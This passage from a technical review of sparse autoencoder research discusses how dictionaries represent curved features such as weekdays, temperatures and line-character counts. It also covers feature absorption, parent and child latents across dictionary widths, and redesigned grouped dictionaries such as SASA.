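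The position of the middle regime is less clear. The capture score peaked at about four active latents, or one per manifold. But the eight manifolds need about 2.6 dimensions each on average, so capturing four of them at once should take ten or eleven active latents. A separate analysis of which latents fire together gave the cleanest groups at 8 to 16 active latents, which fits this estimate better.

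The test is also easier than a language model in that it has almost no superposition. The 48 manifolds together need about 126 dimensions, just under the 128 available.

### Temperatures, years and weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B: L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which trains nested groups of latents. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and they analysed only the dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance. The texts varied one concept at a time, such as an outdoor temperature, a person's age, a colour given by its hexadecimal code or a year.

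Bhalla and colleagues found that none of the usual SAE designs produced compact capture on average. Reconstruction kept improving as they allowed more latents per manifold, and levelled off only well beyond k latents. The curve was represented in the dictionary, but by many partly redundant latents. They therefore place current SAEs in the dilution regime.

Most of the SAEs represented years with some latents that fired every ten years, following the last digit, and others that followed the decade. This is one of the divisions that the number helix allows. It also shows a weakness of using k as the standard. Ten latents for the last digit and twenty for the decade would cover two centuries in an orderly way, but they would count as dilution because thirty is far more than the helix's few dimensions.

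Temperature latents were more local. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's plain-language account of its research, shows one labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the curve and one for extreme heat at the other. The weekday latents picked out individual days, and the shape of the borders between days depended on the SAE type. TopK SAEs separated the days by angle, while L1 SAEs separated them with straight cuts.

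The curves also affect the model's output. Bhalla and colleagues averaged the activations for each weekday and moved an activation in small steps along the straight line from one average to the next. The probabilities of the two answers changed smoothly between Wednesday and Thursday. Moving along the temperature curve similarly shifted the model's output among words such as "freezing", "nice" and "hot".

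These edits show that the directions matter at layer 19, but they are weak evidence that the model represents values between two days. Even if Wednesday and Thursday were separate states and the later layers responded linearly, the scores for the two answers would change at a steady rate and the probability would follow a smooth S-shaped curve. Gupta and colleagues' edits near the output of the same model also produced smooth changes, while their edits at layer 2 produced steps.

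### Grouping latents by when they fire

If a curve is spread over many latents, a researcher who doesn't know the concept in advance has to find out which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. It records only whether each latent is on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1), and gives each pattern the probability

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

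where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents once the state of all the others is known, and it is zero if there is none.

With only two latents, the coupling has a simple formula:

J = ¼ ln [ P(both on) × P(both off) / ( P(only first on) × P(only second on) ) ]

Suppose each of two latents fires on 1% of tokens. If they fire independently, they fire together on 0.01% of tokens and J is 0. If they fire together on 0.5%, J is about 1.3. If they fire together on 0.0001%, J is about −1.2.

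The signs distinguish the three regimes:

| Regime | Latents in the group | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | about k | mostly positive, because the same latents work together everywhere |
| Shattering | many more than k | mostly negative, because each patch has its own latent |
| Dilution | many more than k | mixed, positive where ranges overlap and negative elsewhere |

To form groups, Bhalla and colleagues looked for sets of latents with strong couplings, whether positive or negative, and kept the sets whose activity varied mainly along a few PCA axes. In a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents, this method recovered groups they already knew about, for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group they had not looked for, which follows the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. Their steering experiments covered only temperature,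 age, years, colours and weekdays, so whether the model uses the curve for measurement error and imprecision is still unknown.

Negative couplings alone can't distinguish a curve from a list of categories. Latents for letters and digits in base64 also exclude each other, as would latents for dog breeds that rarely appear in the same text. The PCA check helps with long lists of unrelated alternatives, which need many axes, but not with short lists, which need only a few. A group found this way is therefore a candidate for a curve, and the order of values along it needs separate evidence.

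### Why cosine similarity failed here

Engels and colleagues found weekday rings by clustering latents by cosine similarity, but Bhalla and colleagues could not recover the groups this way in Llama. They took the top three latents for each of three concepts (colours, weekdays and temperature) and compared five similarity measures. Ising couplings separated the concepts clearly, and so did a much simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires when another does. Cosine similarity and the correlation between activation strengths did not separate them.

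Two latents can belong to the same curve without pointing in similar directions. Latents that serve as the axes of a captured plane may be perpendicular. On a flat ring with one latent per day of the week, the cosine between two latents is positive only for neighbouring days. It is −0.22 for days two steps apart and −0.90 for days three steps apart.

Clustering can still succeed if it links each day to its neighbours around the ring. A "weekday" component shared by all seven latents also helps, because it raises every cosine between them. The rings that Engels and colleagues found did have an extra axis for intensity, so the two results are compatible, and cosine clustering can find some curves while missing others.

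The Llama comparison is also small, with nine latents, and its design may have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If the team picked the top three latents by the same step-by-step procedure as in their capture test, each choice removed the part of the curve it explained, so the next latent would tend to point in a different direction. Including all the latents on each curve would make the comparison fairer.

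### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Text with a fixed line width is common in code, emails and scanned documents. To predict the end of a line, a model has to track how many characters the line contains, work out the usual width and judge whether the next word fits. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prose re-wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks well at every width.

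Ten latents tracked the character count in a crosscoder with 10 million latents. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. The ten latents' activations rose and fell smoothly along the line. At the end of one test sentence, for example, two of them were active, covering counts of about 35–55 and 45–65. Latents for higher counts covered wider ranges, much as animals distinguish small numbers more finely than large ones.

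The average activations trace a twisting curve through their six main dimensions. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the ten latents alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the decoder directions. The relative strengths of two or three neighbouring latents give positions between those directions, so the latents do more than sort counts into ten groups.

Storing 150 counts along a straight line would require either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbouring counts, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use too many dimensions. The curve is a compromise, but it has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. The cosine between the vectors for two counts is positive when the counts are close, negative when they are further apart, and positive again when they are further apart still. The decoder directions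 show the same pattern. This is another problem for cosine clustering, because latents that are not neighbours on the curve can have a positive cosine.

Two interventions tested whether the model uses the curve. In the first, deleting the curve's main axes from an early layer had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the second, the team took the final word of a sentence, where the character count was 42, and replaced the part of the activation that encoded this count with the average for another count. Changing the activation within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

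The model also has a curve for line width. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, compare this curve with the one for the count. One head rotates the curves relative to each other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and it responds strongly when the line is nearly full. Other heads use different offsets, and together the heads give a finer estimate of the space left.

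Describing the same step with latents means listing the interactions between individual count latents and width latents. Ten of each would give a hundred pairs. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". They consider the description true but needlessly complicated, because it leaves out the one rotation that explains all the pairs.

The latents were still useful for discovery because they showed the team which quantities to look for. The team had first tried to find the mechanism with probes (readouts trained for a chosen quantity) and made little progress, partly because they didn't know that the model represented count and width separately.

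### Replications in open models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), of the research group T-Tech, repeated much of this work in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested several families of open models. Gemma-2-9B predicted 77.9% of the line breaks correctly, and Qwen3-8B predicted 62.5%. The largest GPT-2 model predicted only 19.7%, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%, so size alone doesn't explain the differences in accuracy. Sinii and Balagansky suspect differences in training data.

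A linear probe could also predict the character count well from the activations of the stronger models. It explained 87% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B and 79% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 36% in GPT-2. Three PCA axes captured 97% of the variation among Llama's average activations, so Llama's curve is flatter than Haiku's.

T-Tech also reports that the curve turns steadily on its first two PCA axes, with a period of about 155 positions in the stronger models, close to the line width of 150. This match is weak evidence of a special circular code, because activations that drifted at random over 150 positions would turn roughly 230° on those axes, compared with about 290° in Llama.

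The best evidence for tiling comes from existing open SAEs. Many of the 20 latents that varied most with position fired on a limited range, and their peaks covered almost the whole line. One in Llama peaked near 62 characters and one in Gemma-2-9B near 69. In both models, the directions of the selected latents spanned a subspace containing nearly the entire curve. This is a weaker check than the one in Haiku, because T-Tech projected the activations onto the latents' directions instead of rebuilding them from how strongly the latents fired. T-Tech did not compare dictionaries of different widths, so the replication supports the curve and the tiling but not the claim that the tiling is canonical.

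In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in bracket depth, code indentation, table positions and the size of numbers, using two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. Latents in the Gemma models tiled bracket depth most clearly. At one layer, 15 of the top 20 fired much more strongly at some depths than on average. For the size of numbers, 12 of the top 20 were selective, but neither the latents nor the average activations formed an orderly sequence.

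Even the clearest case, bracket depth, needs caution. In Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 had its own direction and depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, so a single axis can explain over 90% of the variance just by separating text outside brackets from text inside them. The latents for indentation and table rows also mainly marked the value 0. Some latents appeared in several tasks, and Bassi and Tomar interpret these as marking the beginning of a structure.

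### Whether the tiling is canonical

Gurnee and colleagues compared crosscoders of different sizes and found latents with very similar ranges, which widen gradually in each crosscoder. They conclude that the latents tile the curve "in a canonical way". Bhalla and colleagues argue that several tilings can represent the same curve equally well, which they think could explain why SAEs trained on the same data often learn different latents.

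The first finding is some evidence against the second view. Dictionaries of different sizes start from different random weights, so arbitrary borders should have differed between them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line provides a fixed point. This is plausible because sliding a set of latents along a curve with ends leaves one end poorly covered. An evenly filled ring has no such point, so its borders remain arbitrary. Both teams could therefore be right about different shapes.

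A fixed starting point explains why the borders would agree between two dictionaries that each use ten latents for the curve, but not why a larger dictionary would also use about ten. If it used twenty, nearly all the borders would move, even though the line still began at zero. A limit on the number of useful latents would better explain why the number would stay near ten. Michaud and colleagues found a limit of two latents per dimension for features of varying intensity, which would mean twelve for a six-dimensional curve. That is close to ten, but latents in the arrangement they found should each fire over a large part of the curve, whereas the count latents have limited ranges.

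Gurnee and colleagues found some splitting among three latents that responded to counts of about 20–45. One fired at every line width, one responded more on wide lines, and one responded more to counts close to the end of the line. So extra latents can divide a stretch of the curve by context without dividing it more finely by position.

Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs. Decoder directions matched poorly between them, and activity on random text matched only slightly better, but activity on texts about one of the known concepts agreed strongly. The curve is thus more stable than the latents that represent it. But an SAE's design affects how the curve is divided among its latents, so the comparison can't show that two runs of the same design would divide it differently.

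In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents differed between runs but together occupied much the same subspace, as Bhalla and colleagues' view would predict.

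That subspace, though, had an effective dimension of about 60% of GPT-2's 768, far more than a few rings would occupy. The unstable latents also fired mostly on word fragments, punctuation and similar surface patterns, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. As a group, they don't look like latents for weekdays, years and colours.

Instability doesn't require a curve either. In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues created 80 ordinary features and 20 that were separate directions in a single plane, with no continuous concept behind them. SAEs recovered the ordinary features in nearly every run, but latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

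Other results suggest that latents are fairly stable across dictionary sizes and training data. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs on two text-embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different data shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for PCA. To explain this, Peng and colleagues propose a finite set of basic features that SAEs find in order of frequency, but they did not test curves.

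Neither study can settle the dispute, because both count two latents as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. If a flat ring has four evenly spaced latents and a second dictionary's latents sit exactly halfway between them, each latent is 45° from its nearest counterpart. Their cosine similarity is 0.707, so they count as a match. With more latents, the nearest counterparts are even closer. Tilings with completely arbitrary borders would therefore count as stable. For the same reason, arbitrary borders on a flat, well-covered ring can't explain why some latents fail to reappear by this measure.

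A better test would be to train many SAEs that differ only in their starting weights and measure where each latent's range begins and ends on a labelled curve. The measurement has to be precise, because two sets of latents in unrelated positions can look much alike on a plot of 150 characters. The two count latents with ranges of 35–55 and 45–65, for example, have centres ten characters apart. If a second dictionary's latents had the same spacing but were shifted by a random amount, each of their centres would be only 2.5 characters, on average, from the nearest centre in the first.

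The same experiment should include a curve with ends, such as character count or temperature, and a closed curve, such as hue. Weekdays are less suitable because the seven days can fix the borders. If Gurnee and colleagues are right about the starting point, the borders should match between runs for character count and vary for hue. The hue borders might also match if some colours are much more common than others, so the test would need texts that cover all hues equally. Repeating it at several widths would show whether the number of latents on each curve levels off.

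Agreement between runs would not show whether the model uses the borders. The same objective applied to the same curve could produce the same ten pieces every time, even if the model treats every count alike. Researchers could check by moving activations along the curve in small steps and measuring how the attention heads respond. If the model uses the borders, the response should change most sharply there. Gurnee and colleagues' account, in which each head rotates the whole curve, suggests that the response would not change most sharply at the borders.

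## Parent and child latents as dictionaries grow

Because of feature absorption, someone using an animal latent to find texts about animals may miss those about dogs. Chanin and colleagues looked for such gaps in real language models, using spelling as their test case.

### A latent that skips "short"

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", preceded by a few solved examples, and recorded the activation at the word (here, "dog"). In this task, "starts with S" is a parent concept, and every word that starts with S is a child. They trained a linear probe on 80% of the words to predict the first letter from the activation, then compared it with the best single latent for each letter on the remaining words.

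Their score, F1, combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of the letter's words on which it fires). A perfect latent scores 1. None of the SAEs matched the probe. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents per activation, and the reverse in SAEs with many.

One Gemma Scope SAE, with about 16,000 latents at layer 3, has a latent that looks like a detector for "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. This latent doesn't fire on "short", although a probe for "starts with S" classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. A latent for "short" and its variants fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction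 to the reconstruction.

Switching off the "short" latent sharply lowered the model's score for the letter S compared with other letters. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model uses the first letter of "short", but the SAE stores that information in a latent most people would label with the word's meaning.

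### How common the gaps are

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues first had to separate absorption from harmless splitting. For example, one SAE has a latent that fires on words beginning with "l" and another that fires on words beginning with "L". This split is harmless because both latents are easy to find and together they cover the letter. To detect such splits, the team added latents to a probe one at a time and counted a new latent as part of a split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03.

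They then collected the words for which the linear probe identified the letter but all of that letter's latents were off. Such a word counts as absorbed if one other latent clearly accounts for the model's answer. That latent must have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and switching it off must lower the model's score by at least 1.0 more than switching off any other latent does. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

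Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. The rate was higher with 65,000 latents than with 16,000, higher when fewer latents were active, and varied widely from letter to letter. They also found absorption in L1 dictionaries for two smaller models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, and in TopK dictionaries for Llama.

These rates are probably too low, since the test excludes words for which several latents share the parent's direction and words on which the parent latent still fires weakly. The test also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. In later layers, the model has already copied the letter to the position where it writes the answer, so changing the activation at the word has little effect.

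The wider dictionaries were also less useful for changing the model's behaviour. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the latent for another letter, the model's answer changed more reliably with 16,000 latents than with 65,000. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for SAEs, shows a similar trade-off. Larger dictionaries generally reconstruct activations better and have latents that are easier to interpret individually, but they can be worse at isolating a concept unless their design has a built-in hierarchy.

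### Moving latents between dictionaries

Absorption concerns a parent that the dictionary still contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked more broadly whether any dictionary width gives the right list of units. They call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they copied latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. A copied latent is novel if it lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, because it contains information the smaller SAE lacked. If it raises the error, it duplicates something already there and can replace the old latents it resembles. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified latents by their highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE. For GPT-2 small,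 latents below 0.7 counted as novel. For Gemma 2 2B, the cut-off that best predicted the effect on the error was 0.4.

One study trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the smallest. One of them fires on "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, compared with an 18% reduction from using the larger SAE instead. About half of the benefit of doubling the width therefore came from information that the smaller SAE had missed.

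The other 879 latents each resemble at least one of the 768 older ones, so at least 111 of them must share their closest older match with another latent. Some are ordinary splits. Others resemble several older latents, which suggests that the larger SAE has combined them, as it might combine "blue" and "square" into "blue square".

### Taking latents apart

If wide SAEs contain such combinations, it should be possible to split the combinations into their parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used an average of four of them to rebuild each direction.

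The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The rugby latent included parts for sports, Ireland and words starting with R. The first-letter parts are a sign of absorption, because a latent for one word again contains the direction for its first letter. To check the breakdowns more widely, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

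The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Four directions picked from 2,304 random ones would explain only about 5%, so the latents do share many components. The components closely resembled the latents of an ordinary GPT-2 SAE with 3,072 latents. Replacing the meta-SAE's directions with their nearest equivalents from an ordinary SAE of similar size made its reconstructions only slightly worse.

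Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary width gives a canonical list of features, because narrow dictionaries are incomplete and wide ones contain combinations. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. They acknowledge that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs.

Their evidence that narrow dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than their evidence that the latents of wide ones are only combinations, because a hierarchy would also produce shared components. In a three-level tree with equal steps, a merged latent for "dog" has two thirds of its squared length in the components for "animal" and "mammal", and one third in a component specific to "dog". A meta-SAE would find the two shared components but would probably miss the specific one, because no other latent contains it. The 45% of variance that the GPT-2 meta-SAE leaves unexplained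 may include many such specific components. So the model may well have a specific feature for Einstein, which the SAE has merged with its parents.

### A theory in which the parent comes back

Peng and colleagues are much more optimistic about wide dictionaries. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features, which they call atoms, from a fixed list. They prove that if the atoms occur in enough different combinations, any shorter list that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries at once.

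Their "recovery principle" applies to SAEs that are too narrow to include every atom. Suppose that such an SAE may use K latents per activation and that its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It then recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is the probability that the atom is present, m is the dictionary width, T(m) is the sum of these probabilities for all atoms beyond the m most frequent, and C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) falls, so more atoms meet the condition and none that met it before drop out. The guarantee is weak, though. If the probability of the ith most frequent atom is proportional to i^(−1.5), the guaranteed number of atoms grows only as the cube root of the width, so doubling it takes eight times as many latents. Peng and colleagues recovered many more than this in simulations.

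The theory makes three predictions. Many latents in a narrow SAE should have matches in every wider one. SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. And a wide enough SAE should have latents for both parents and children, even if a narrower one has lost the parent.

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using TopK SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072. They raised the number of active latents from 32 in the narrowest SAEs to 128 in the widest.

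The share of directions with matches at every larger width fell from about 70% at 4,096 latents to 48% for the Google model and 39% for the Nvidia model at 32,768. For two Google-model SAEs of the same width that differed only in random seed, the share of directions with matches also fell, from 87% at 4,096 latents to 54% at 32,768, so much of the decline may come from chance in training rather than further splitting. Latents that fired often were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts, although this relationship was weaker in the narrowest SAEs.

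Peng and colleagues looked for parent and child latents using hierarchies of word prefixes, places and biological species. They chose the best latent for each category on half of the data and calculated its F1 on the other half. Average F1 was highest in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents for every level of all three hierarchies.

The prefix test is the closest to the spelling experiments by Chanin and colleagues. In the SAEs for the Google model, the best latent for words starting with "a" fired on these shares of words:

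| Dictionary width | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each fired on 78–89% of the words starting with their prefix, and their directions included a component of "a". The parent latent for "a" therefore missed most of the words these latents covered. At a width of 131,072, the parent latent fired on nearly all of those words again, while latents for the two-letter prefixes remained.

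### Why the number of active latents matters

Peng and colleagues explain this recovery with "molecules", their term for latents that mix several atoms. Suppose a model has atoms for pet, dog and cat. With one latent for all three, the best direction is mostly "pet", and the latent fires on every pet. With two, the best choices are "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent fires on every pet. With three, each atom can have its own latent.

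A third latent isn't enough by itself, because an SAE with a sparsity penalty still does better by merging the parent into each child. The proof by Peng and colleagues removes this advantage by allowing the SAE two active latents for each family present, one for the parent and one for the child, with no reward for using fewer.

The proof also assumes that the strengths of parent and child vary separately and that the child can be stronger than the parent. If a text is strongly about a dog but only weakly about pets, a merged "pet and dog" latent adds too much "pet". The parent latent can't remove the excess because latents can't have negative strengths. In the toy example by Chanin and colleagues, both strengths were always 1, so merging left no error.

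In the experiments, too, the number of active latents seems to matter more than the width. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower SAEs 128 active latents as well, the parent's F1 no longer dropped at middle widths. They infer that feature splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. Their evidence is strongest for prefixes, the only hierarchy for which they traced the loss and return of individual parents.

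### An earlier finding of families

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) had already found parent and child latents together in SAEs for text embeddings. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained TopK SAEs with 3,072 to 9,216 latents on embeddings of about 425,000 astronomy and computer science abstracts. They looked for "feature families" within a single SAE, each with a general latent that fires often and several specific ones that fire less often.

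Their method links latents that fire on the same abstracts, keeps the strongest links that don't form a loop, and points each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one. It then removes the parents and repeats the search to find smaller families. A typical family had five to seven members. In astronomy, children fired with their parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with each other, compared with 1.2 to 3.5 times in computer science.

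The method discards every link that would break the tree shape, so the shape is not evidence of a hierarchy. Differences in firing rate alone can also produce high ratios. If latents fired independently, a parent that fires ten times as often as each of its children would still occur with each child ten times as often as two children occur together. The families included only 23–41% of the latents, after the team set aside those that were hard to interpret.

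Peng and colleagues later used a stricter test on their largest SAE for the Google model. To count as a parent, a latent had to fire in at least 70% of the cases where the child fired, with an allowance for small samples, and the child had to fire in at most half of the parent's cases. This gave 114,762 parent–child pairs, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. These pairs are much better evidence that general and specific latents can coexist, but they don't rule out absorption, because a food latent that missed a quarter of the texts about potatoes would still qualify as a parent.

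### Whether the results conflict

Latents that persist across widths could still be affected by absorption, because Peng and colleagues mainly measured persistence by decoder direction. In the toy example of absorption, the parent latent kept its direction, so it would count as a perfect match. Peng and colleagues also compared latents by when and how strongly they fire, and by this measure about 60–66% of those in the SAEs with 4,096 latents persisted. But this test can also miss absorption, because it counts two latents as a match if their correlation is at least 0.7. If a rare latent stopped firing on half of its usual inputs and otherwise stayed the same, its correlation with the original latent would still be about 0.7.

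The shares of matching latents don't conflict either. Leask and colleagues counted how many latents in a larger SAE are new, while Peng and colleagues counted how many in a smaller SAE survive. If the width doubles and each old latent can match only one new latent, at least half of the larger SAE must be unmatched, even if every old latent survives. The 43% that Leask and colleagues found is therefore about what we would expect from the recovery principle.

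The prefix results bear directly on absorption because they show which words the parent latent fires on. At the largest width, it missed at most 7% of the words in the four groups. But the places hierarchy provides little evidence about whether parent and child latents fire together. Peng and colleagues embedded each city in one question about its country and another about its continent, because no SAE could reliably detect the continent without the question. They therefore never checked whether a country latent and its continent latent fire on the same activation.

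The SAEs also had different limits on active latents. Leask and colleagues increased the width 128-fold, but the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44. Under the molecule account, a wide SAE should merge parents with children in these conditions. Width alone evidently doesn't prevent merging, since their SAE with 49,152 latents had 64 latents per dimension of GPT-2's activations, compared with at most 43 in the experiments by Peng and colleagues.

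Chanin and colleagues found less absorption in a language model when more latents were active, which agrees with Peng and colleagues. But absorption never disappeared, and letter latents became less precise when many latents were active. Chanin and colleagues compared only two Gemma Scope widths, so they could have missed a recovery in wider dictionaries. *HiPACE* (2026), a more recent study, still cites their result that absorption gets worse with width.

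It is also unclear whether language model SAEs can become wide enough for the parents to return. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, uses dictionaries with fewer latents than features, on the assumption that this is always the case for language models. The recovery principle still implies that SAEs will recover the most frequent atoms. These should include first letters, since nearly every word has one. But each parent in the proof has just two children, whereas "starts with S" has thousands of words below it. Such a large family could remain in the middle stage at dictionary sizes far beyond those at which a small family recovers its parent.

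Both studies that found parent and child latents together used text embeddings. Embedding models learn to give related texts similar vectors, so broad topics may make up a larger part of their representations than in a language model that predicts the next token. Peng and colleagues leave studying the layers of ordinary language models to future work. A direct test would repeat the absorption measurements on Gemma while increasing both the dictionary width and the number of active latents.

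### Animals or attributes

Even if a wide SAE recovered every parent and child, the tree might not match the variables the model uses. Interpretability researchers have debated this on a forum, using an imaginary model with a thousand animal features in a space of only 50 dimensions, which correspond to attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. Each animal's direction is a mixture of these attributes. The elephant direction, for example, combines large size, grey colour and little fur.

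Some parts of the model read the animal directions, for example to recall facts about elephants. Other parts read the attribute directions. The model can infer that an animal may cause allergies from its furriness alone, and it may use a single size direction for elephants, houses and economies. All 1,050 features are then real in the sense that some part of the model uses them, and each has its own direction.

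No dictionary can include all of these features at their true strengths. The animals alone already add up to the full activation, and so do the attributes, so including both would give twice the activation:

Σ (animal strength × animal direction) + Σ (attribute strength × attribute direction) = 2 × activation

A researcher could halve every strength, but then no latent would equal a variable the model uses. The allergy rule would depend on a thousand latents in a dictionary of animals, and recalling a fact about elephants would depend on 50 latents in a dictionary of attributes.

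SAE training would favor latents for animals over latents for attributes, since a text about an elephant then needs one active latent instead of up to 50. With more latents, the SAE could also represent rarer animals and breeds, and its latents might form a neat tree. The tree would describe which animals the texts mention, but it would hide the attributes that much of the model uses.

This is compatible with the uniqueness theorem by Peng and colleagues. They prove that a shorter list must sometimes use at least twice as many entries, as the attribute list does. The theorem therefore picks out the animals because they give a sparser description. It doesn't show that the model makes no use of the attributes.

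Several researchers replied that the imaginary model has no concept of an elephant. If it represents an elephant only as a set of attributes, it can't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with the same size, colour and fur. The attributes would then be the real units, and a good dictionary should find them instead of their combinations, just as it should find "blue" and "square" instead of "blue square". On this view, the example reveals a fault in SAEs but not in the idea of a dictionary.

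The reply was that parts of the model still read the elephant direction, and these parts are very hard to recognise when the model is described in terms of attributes. The model can also represent unusual animals to some extent, for example by adding the "tiny" direction to the elephant direction. The two would interfere only slightly, with an overlap of about 1/√50, or 0.14.

Another reply was that a researcher could choose the shortest description for each input. An ordinary rabbit would need only "rabbit", and an unusually cute one would need "rabbit" plus a little "cute". This would be easier to understand than either list alone. But an ordinary rabbit is already somewhat cute, so the strength of "cute" in this description would not be the value that the rest of the model reads. To find those values, a researcher would have to start with the model's weights and work out which directions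 each part of the computation reads.

The example is hypothetical and comes with no measurements of how often real models work this way. The meta-SAE results show that latents have attribute-like components, such as "German" and "scientist" in the Einstein latent, but Leask and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-2 uses those components separately. Chanin and colleagues ran such a test for spelling, with the "short" latent. In that task, the model used an attribute that "short" shares with thousands of other words, even though the SAE had represented it as part of one word.

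## Redesigned dictionaries as a test

If the usual SAE design causes splitting, a different design should reduce it. Researchers have built some dictionaries that represent a whole ring or curve in one unit, to suit curved geometry, and others that keep a parent latent active alongside its children, to suit hierarchical geometry. If such a dictionary splits features less and still reconstructs activations about as well, the usual design caused part of the splitting.

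A method that assumes groups will tend to return groups, which weakens this test. Sorting an ordinary dictionary's latents into groups of eight would cut the number of units eightfold and change nothing else. A lower count is therefore not enough. A good group should also cover a whole concept, leave out unrelated ones and affect the model's output when researchers edit it.

### Groups of directions in language models

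Dalili and Mahdavi designed the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), which replaces single latents with groups of r directions. The encoder computes r numbers for each group k, written zₖ = Eₖx. SASA keeps the s groups whose lists of numbers have the greatest length as vectors, sets the rest to zero, and adds up Dₖzₖ for the groups it kept. Within an active group, every number can take any value, positive or negative, without affecting sparsity. Training minimises

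‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σₖ ‖DₖEₖ‖∗

The second term is a rank penalty. For each group, it adds up how strongly the encoder and decoder together stretch activations along each of several perpendicular axes. Removing axes that a group hardly uses lowers its penalty.

SASA can reconstruct every point on a flat ring with one active group of width two, so dividing the ring into arcs no longer has an advantage. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a version of this for a single feature that fills a sphere evenly, when only one group may be active. If two groups shared the sphere, each would still need all of the sphere's dimensions, and the rank penalty would count them twice. The proof doesn't cover activations that contain several features.

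On the synthetic data, a tight budget had made a TopK SAE scatter each 16-dimensional feature over hundreds of latents. SASA used about two groups of eight per feature, the minimum possible. With the same number of active directions, SASA explained 83% of each feature's variance, while TopK explained 47%. SASA did worse than TopK on one-dimensional features, explaining 92% of their variance compared with over 99%.

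The best-known comparison on a real model concerns months in Mistral 7B. Dalili and Mahdavi looked for units that fired on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month name and on fewer than 1% of other tokens. They found 77 latents in a published SAE and 8 groups in SASA. But each group has eight directions, so the comparison is between 77 directions and 64. The SASA dictionary was also half as wide, so months took up a larger share of its directions (0.20%, compared with 0.12%). The count is therefore poor evidence that SASA splits features less. The averages for the twelve months form a complete ring, in calendar order, within one group, which is more telling than the count.

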